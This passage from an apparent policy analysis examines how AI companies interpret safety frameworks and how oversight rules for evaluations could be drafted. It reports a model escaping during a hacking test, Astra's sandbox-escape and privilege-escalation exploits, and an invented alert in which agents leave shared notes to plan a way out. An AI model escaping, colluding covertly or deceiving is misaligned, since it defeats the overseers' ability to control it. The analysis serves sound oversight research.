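OpenAI repeated the phrase "of all severity levels" without defining it, but the evidence it published suggests what it considers sufficient. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. That is close to the severe attacks Johnston had thought the phrase might require. A future committee could use Astra as a precedent, much as monitors can turn a standard into something like a rule by recording their decisions.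 The precedent is less helpful for interpreting "many", since these examples involve one browser and one operating system, though OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published.

The instruction to halt development also needed interpretation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, but let work on Astra continue where it met new security requirements. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

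A strict reader could object that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, because in February OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards. OpenAI can reply that the duty to halt begins only when it decides that a model is Critical, and that by then the safeguards were ready. On that reading, a company can avoid a full halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment. That might be a sensible way to work, and OpenAI did accept costly delays, but whether development must halt then depends as much on when the committee decides as on what the model can do.

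### The promised new text

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the old document unsuited to the systems it was now building. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 text.

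OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from 18 November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. These are much of what the new version is supposed to cover, but the post is not a new framework. So there is no new wording on autonomy or "all severity levels" to compare with the old, ten months after OpenAI promised to make the autonomy condition more explicit.

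It is also unclear how OpenAI has reorganised the staff who do this work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four outside organisations begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company in November. These assessors can test whether a safeguard works, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide whether the framework required it.

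### What counts as deployment

The July attack revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy, so OpenAI was required to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. But the framework requires those safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is an evaluation, not a deployment.

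Google had faced a similar question in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March without a model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told *TechCrunch* that the company had not published one because the release was "experimental", and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published one in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, they argued that a company deploys a model when the public can use it. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

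Google's distinction makes sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, whose feedback may change the model before launch, but less sense for a model that anyone can open in a browser. If a safety report is meant to inform people about the risks of a system they can already use, the label on the release shouldn't matter.

Companies can also dispute whether a model is new. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 update of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released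 Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Gallagher reports no confirmation of this from Google.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

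### Anthropic's departures and the pressure to read leniently

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had fallen short of the letter of the previous version in a few cases, a rare example of a company reporting its own lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also thought that standard techniques might have improved its models' performance slightly in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created little risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

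The late evaluations broke a clear rule, but the rule on recording changes was unclear and caused confusion. Anthropic excused both by appealing to the policy's purpose, since the models were still well below the danger thresholds. That excuse is plausible for a three-day delay, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and outsiders had to rely on its account of how far the models were from the thresholds.

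In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which, according to Gallagher, dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, he had little reason to invent it, and his account is unusually direct testimony that a strict consequence can influence how people read a threshold.

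Companies can also reduce the pressure by promising less in the document that binds them. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53. The document keeps the phrase "of all severity levels" for its top cybersecurity tier, but in the section on safeguards OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to "acceptable levels". In its announcement of the document, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

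Critics would find it harder to repeat February's accusation under the new document, because they would have to prove that a safeguard was inappropriate instead of pointing to one that was missing. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who defends such flexibility by arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. But SB 53, which Gallagher says carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, also gives companies a reason to keep their most specific promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

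## What tests of drafting methods suggest for AI oversight rules

OpenAI promised in February 2026 to make the autonomy condition in its safety framework more explicit. Researchers can test whether such a change works by giving people two versions of a text and comparing what they do with each. Several have done this with picture labels, climate reports and online comments. None recruited people who oversee AI, and in the experiments closest to AI oversight, most of the readers were AI models.

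### Finding the unclear cases before the rule is final

People who write instructions often don't notice what is unclear about them. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) therefore asked crowdworkers to search the web for pictures that made the question "Is there a dog in this image?" hard to answer, and to name each problem in a few words. The person who had written the question then decided some of these cases and added the answers to the instructions.

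The workers found problems that the researchers had missed. One submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", which turned out to be a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what others had already found, 93% of their examples were plausible, compared with 60% when they worked alone. However, each condition had only 15 examples.

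The researchers then compared different instructions in six labelling tasks. In each task, workers couldn't be sure what the question was meant to cover. For example, one "dog" question was meant to include wolves and foxes, because the imaginary client was building a system to avoid animals. Nine workers judged each of 40 images under each set of instructions.

| What workers saw with the question | Average accuracy in six tasks (%) | Accuracy when "dog" included wolves and foxes (%) |
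|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72 | 70 |
| Random examples | 78 | 66 |
| Pictures of unclear cases | 86 | 90 |
| Names of unclear cases | 89 | 91 |
| Pictures and names | 89 | 87 |

Random examples helped on average, but examples of unclear cases helped more. Workers could also apply an answer about one case to similar cases. In the task with wolves and foxes, the instructions ruled out robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed ones. Workers who saw the names of unclear cases still rejected every stuffed dog, while workers who saw no examples rejected stuffed dogs only 22% of the time.

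In two tasks, workers who saw random examples judged only about 42% of the unclear images correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Monitors may likewise all read a draft in a way the drafter never intended, and a company that checks the draft by asking whether they agree could miss the problem.

These questions were much vaguer than most oversight procedures, and the researchers chose the intended meanings and the examples. But the method is easy enough to try. A company could ask ten monitors each to invent an alert that a draft procedure doesn't clearly cover, then have the drafter explain how to handle the ones that matter. The Danish clinicians did something similar when they reviewed a transfer guideline in an hour and a half.

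Evidence from real workplaces is weaker. *Barriers to compliance with guidelines for health personnel in hospital* (Evenstad, Larsen and Gravningen, 2020), a Norwegian study, found that guidelines were harder to follow if staff considered them illogical or irrelevant. This is a reason to consult staff on a draft, but it doesn't show that consulting them works. Solem and Kongsvik describe a 12-year safety programme for crews on vessels working for an oil company. Surveys every two years found growing trust in the company and more attention to safety, and Antonsen and colleagues linked some of the changes to a better safety culture. But Solem and Kongsvik concede that the results are difficult to attribute to the programme, and such surveys can't isolate the effect of rewriting a procedure.

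### Putting numbers beside words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses phrases such as "very likely" and gives each phrase a fixed numerical meaning. A table in its reports lists the numbers, but readers tend to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends.

Budescu (2016) summarises a 2014 experiment that tried a different format. Researchers randomly assigned participants either to read sentences from an IPCC report with the table to refer to, or to read them with the numbers included in the text, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People who saw the numbers in the text gave estimates closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the phrases. The results were similar across the 24 countries and 17 languages in the experiment.

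Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's numerical definitions, even with those definitions in front of them. Budescu told the reporters that some participants may not have been able to set aside their own opinion of how likely the events were.

This suggests that oversight procedures should put a number next to the probability word, not in a glossary, which a monitor is unlikely to open during a night shift. The tendency to read such words as closer to 50% than intended could be especially harmful when a procedure requires action on a small chance. A monitor who has to pause a system at "a slight risk" may wait for a substantial one. However, participants in the experiment only interpreted a sentence, and nobody has shown that people act differently when the number is there.

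### Definitions, reasons and past decisions

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether clearer definitions help people agree. The three independently sorted 100 political texts by whether each text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale like kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then revised the instructions with clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they sorted the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

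Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the researchers had already seen the texts and had written the new instructions themselves. But most of the recent AI models they tested also matched the researchers' judgments more closely under the new instructions, which suggests that the wording mattered too.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports an even larger increase. Its annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise, and their agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three sets of texts as the researchers refined the guidelines. One change required annotators to write out the premises and conclusion they thought they had found. This gives some support to asking monitors to write down their reasons, but the annotators were also gaining experience, and no comparison group kept the old guidelines.

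A company can show overseers how it decided earlier cases instead of improving a rule. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with 95 people, who either moderated comments for one of three Reddit communities or rated how toxic social media posts were. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked which ones applied, and software then derived the decision from those.

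In four of the five groups, decisions bound by past cases matched the group's known judgements more often than decisions based on guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points. When the same participants read the cases and then made their own decision, those four groups were not significantly more accurate than with guidelines. In the fifth group, past cases helped only when participants used them as examples and were not bound by them.

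The study defined accuracy as agreement with what the community had decided or how its members had rated a post. Past decisions by the same group are a good guide to those judgments, but they would be a worse guide to whether an AI system is dangerous, especially if the earlier decisions were wrong.

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) offers a useful format for such a record. Two annotators kept disagreeing about which policy documents were related, so the researchers collected 90 cases, each with both original answers, the agreed answer and the reasons for it. They also prepared 30 new cases to measure agreement before and after people studied the collection. An AI company could test its own record the same way.

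### Using AI models to find unclear rules

AI models can test a draft on thousands of cases, far more than the few dozen that ten human reviewers can manage. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the documents that companies write to govern how their models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers scored every answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. They took a wide spread of scores as a sign that the rules might be unclear.

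To check this, Zhang and colleagues had three AI evaluators compare the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. All five models broke the rules in 0.7% of cases where they largely agreed and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. The researchers traced the examples they examined to rules that conflicted or were open to interpretation. For instance, a rule to assume good intentions can clash with a restriction on dangerous information.

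The evaluators also disagreed. One marked 48% of the answers as problematic, while the other two marked about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One evaluator accepted the resulting list of topics because everything in it was true, while another thought leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factual.

Zhang and colleagues didn't rewrite the unclear rules and retest them, so their work supports a method for finding unclear rules, but not for fixing them. He, Nadeem and colleagues tried to fix unclear rules in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They took 56 rules from the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and asked five AI judges whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed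 with the others in more than half the conversations.

One of the two remedies they tried was to keep a rule's wording and give every judge the same method of reading it, such as a narrow reading, which they compare to textualism, or a broad one, which they compare to purposivism. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules they tested, although for some rules only a few of the 12 methods helped.

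The other remedy was to have an AI model rewrite five of the rules. A second model then applied the old and new versions to 5,000 conversations, using each of the 12 methods. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 if all 12 readings give the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on a rule about torture and slavery, and from 0.413 to 0.033 on a rule about threats to humanity. Seven people compared the old and new wording, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the researchers selected.

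The rule about torture and slavery shows why agreement among readers isn't enough. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" them, while the new version required it not to "promote or condone" them. A recipe for soup doesn't oppose slavery, so a literal reader could say it breaks the original rule. It doesn't promote slavery either, so everyone can agree it complies with the new one. But an answer that describes slavery neutrally would also comply with the new version, and the author of the original might have wanted more than that. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

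AI judges can also reach different verdicts when a policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent, and asked AI judges to apply each version to records of what AI agents had done. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. For three of the four main models, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start. A more powerful model showed no effect beyond normal variation, so this problem may be fading. By comparison, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed 32% to 71% of verdicts.

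There is some evidence that AI models can stand in for people when searching for ambiguous cases. In the 14 sets of political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, 13 AI models disagreed roughly three times as much over texts that divided the human coders as over texts the coders all coded the same way. A drafter could therefore have several models apply a procedure to a set of alerts, collect the alerts they disagree about, and ask a few monitors about those. The monitors would still have to confirm that the ambiguity was real, and the drafter would have to decide what the rule should mean.

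### One rule in three versions

These findings can be applied to an instruction that an AI company might plausibly give its staff: "Stop the evaluation if the model behaves unsafely." The word "unsafely" leaves almost everything open. As a rule, the instruction could read:

> Stop the evaluation if the model contacts any system that is not on the test's list.

As a standard, it could read:

> Stop the evaluation if there is a credible risk that the model will do harm outside the test.

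A mixed version needs more words:

> The purpose of this rule is to keep the model from reaching or changing anything outside the test. Pause the evaluation if the model contacts a system that is not on the test's list, uses a password or key that the test did not supply, or interferes with its own monitoring. The purpose can justify a pause when none of these triggers occurs, but it cannot justify ignoring one. Pause also if the safety engineer on call cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes of an alert. That engineer decides whether to resume or stop, and the team running the evaluation cannot overrule the decision. Log the alert, the decision and the reason before the outcome is known. Follow earlier log entries until the head of safety changes them.

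The time limit resembles the one OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. The named decider follows from Gaube and colleagues' argument that an organisation has to allocate oversight tasks explicitly when it divides them among several people. The table applies each version to the same four invented alerts.

| Alert and its true cause | Rule | Standard | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scans a server on the list 40 times. (Harmless: this is the task.) | Continue | Continue | Continue |
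| The model downloads a common code library from a public site that isn't on the list. (Harmless) | Stop | Probably continue | Pause, then resume after a check |
| The model finds a password in a log file and uses it to open another team's folder on a listed server. (Dangerous) | Continue | Probably stop | Pause, then stop |
| The model leaves notes in a shared folder, and nobody can tell what they are for. (Dangerous: other agents are using them to plan a way out.) | Continue | Depends on the reader | Pause after 30 minutes |

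The rule causes one needless stop and misses both dangers. The drafter could add a trigger for stolen passwords, but could have covered the notes only by anticipating them. The standard works well in clear cases but doesn't settle the last one. The mixed version catches both dangers, but it also causes a needless pause and leaves a half-hour in which the agents can keep reading each other's notes.

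A different set of four alerts could make the simple rule look best. If the model tried to reach an outside system at three in the morning, a junior monitor could apply the rule in seconds, while a colleague using the standard might still be deciding whom to contact. The mixed version would perform badly in a week with 50 strange but harmless alerts, because it could require a pause for each one.

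### Putting a number on "credible risk"

The mixed version is still unclear because people can disagree about when they have "ruled out" danger. One way to settle this is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let *c* be the harm from a needless stop, *L* the harm from a missed danger, and *p* the probability that an alert signals a real danger.

If the evaluation continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*, because the stop is needless only when there is no danger. Stopping is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

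*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a needless stop wastes one day of work and a missed danger does as much harm as losing 50 days, then *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An overseer should stop the evaluation whenever the chance of danger is above that threshold, even if the alert is almost certainly harmless.

This calculation assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, because the model has already copied some data, the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4%. The harm from each stop may also grow with repetition, since monitors who see many pauses reveal no problem may stop taking alerts seriously.

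Two readers of the standard can agree about the evidence and still act differently. After reading the mysterious notes, Leila and Hugh both put the chance of real danger at 10%. Leila takes "credible risk" to mean that harm is more likely than not, so she lets the evaluation continue. Hugh takes it to mean a risk that a sensible person wouldn't dismiss, so he stops the evaluation. Over 100 such alerts, Leila would miss ten real dangers, losing 500 days, while Hugh would make 90 needless stops, losing 90 days. Teaching Leila more about AI agents wouldn't help, because she already judges the danger as well as Hugh does.

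Professional reviewers also have difficulty with policy categories that depend on a user's intent or on qualifications about risk. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers rated the rules in several safety policies for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and they tended to agree less about these categories. OpenAI's revised criteria for police referrals still present this difficulty because they require an "imminent and credible risk".

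Following the IPCC experiment, a drafter could write "a credible risk (2% or more)", and Leila would know that her reading was wrong. But few people can tell by instinct whether a chance is 1% or 4%, so overseers also need a record of how similar alerts turned out. If three of the last 60 were dangerous, the rate is about 5%, and the overseer should pause. It takes much more evidence to justify continuing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, a company would need about 150 similar alerts in a row without a real danger (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A new model might also behave differently from the one that produced the record.

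### Long rules and convenient readings

One objection to detailed rules is that people follow the words and forget the aim. Some nurses scanned a spare barcode because a computer required a scan, and players who had to match each other's answers chose the literal reading. The mixed version tries to limit this by requiring overseers to pause when the rule's purpose calls for it, even if no listed trigger applies. This gives them a reason to act on unlisted problems but doesn't make them look for those problems.

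Rules can also get longer as people clarify them, as Boeing's instruction on removing parts did until it ran to more than 50 pages. More text gives readers more chances to make mistakes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that people who judged images under different policies could easily misjudge one when a small clause changed the right answer. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, two of the weaker AI models did worse with the clearer but longer instructions. The red-teaming simulation by Feffer and colleagues also gives no reason to think that more specific instructions are always better.

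A company could limit the list of triggers to one page and require anyone who adds one to remove or merge another. It could also have all of them expire when a new model arrives, since Kaplow's model implies that a detailed rule has to last long enough to justify the work of writing it. But a busy team may let a useful trigger expire and never replace it.

Discretion has the opposite problem, because an engineer whose project is late has a reason to judge an alert harmless. The mixed version therefore gives the decision to the safety engineer instead of the team running the evaluation, and requires a written reason before the outcome is known, so that it is harder to adjust afterwards. But the safety engineer works for the same company and may feel a weaker version of the same pressure.

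A convenient judgement can also go unnoticed in the cost threshold. If a company values a missed danger at five days of work instead of 50, the threshold becomes 1/6, about 17%, and the company can let the evaluation continue after most alerts. Using a number still helps because the company has to choose it before anyone knows which alert it will affect, and because others can challenge it.

A binding log can entrench a self-serving or mistaken decision, so someone senior should review new entries within days. The decider also needs the power to pause for a reason not in the log, because an old entry may describe a less capable model.

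### How well the evidence supports each recommendation

In the table, "tested" means researchers changed a text or the way people used it and measured the effect on their answers. None of those people oversaw AI. "Inferred" means the recommendation rests on problems or patterns seen in other fields. "Untested" means no experiment with people directly supports it.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
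|---|---|---|
| Have users find unclear cases before a rule takes effect, and add the answers to it | Tested | Picture labelling (Pradhan and colleagues) |
| Put a number beside a word for probability, in the same sentence | Tested | Climate reports (Budescu) |
| Make later decisions follow logged ones | Tested | Online comments and posts, with gains in four of five groups (Chen and Zhang) |
| Define terms and list what they include and exclude | Tested, but on only three people | Political texts, sorted by the researchers who wrote the definitions (Nakamura and colleagues) |
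| Name one person who decides | Inferred | Confusion over responsibility in intensive care |
| Keep the text short, and replace old wording instead of adding to it | Inferred | Boeing's instruction on removing parts |
| Use disagreement among AI models to find unclear wording | Inferred | Political texts that divided both people and models |
| Tell overseers whether to read a rule narrowly or broadly | Untested on people | AI judges (He and colleagues) |
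| Let a stated purpose add pauses but never excuse ignoring a trigger | Untested | Argument only |
| Pause when nobody can rule out danger in time | Untested | OpenAI's practice, without a comparison |
| Set the threshold from the costs of both mistakes | Untested | Arithmetic, which doesn't show that people can apply it |

The mixed version has also not been tested as a whole, and its parts could interfere with each other. For example, an engineer who knows that every decision will bind colleagues may hesitate to make one and so rely on the automatic pause far more often than the drafter expected.

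A company could compare the three versions by randomly assigning monitors to them and giving everyone the same alerts, whose causes the researchers know. If each monitor judged one alert, the test would need about 80 monitors per version to reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 80% correct. Few companies can spare that many, but a smaller group could judge several alerts each, or several companies could run the test together. The researchers should count needless stops and missed dangers separately, because a version that led monitors to stop every evaluation would prevent missed dangers but cause many needless stops.
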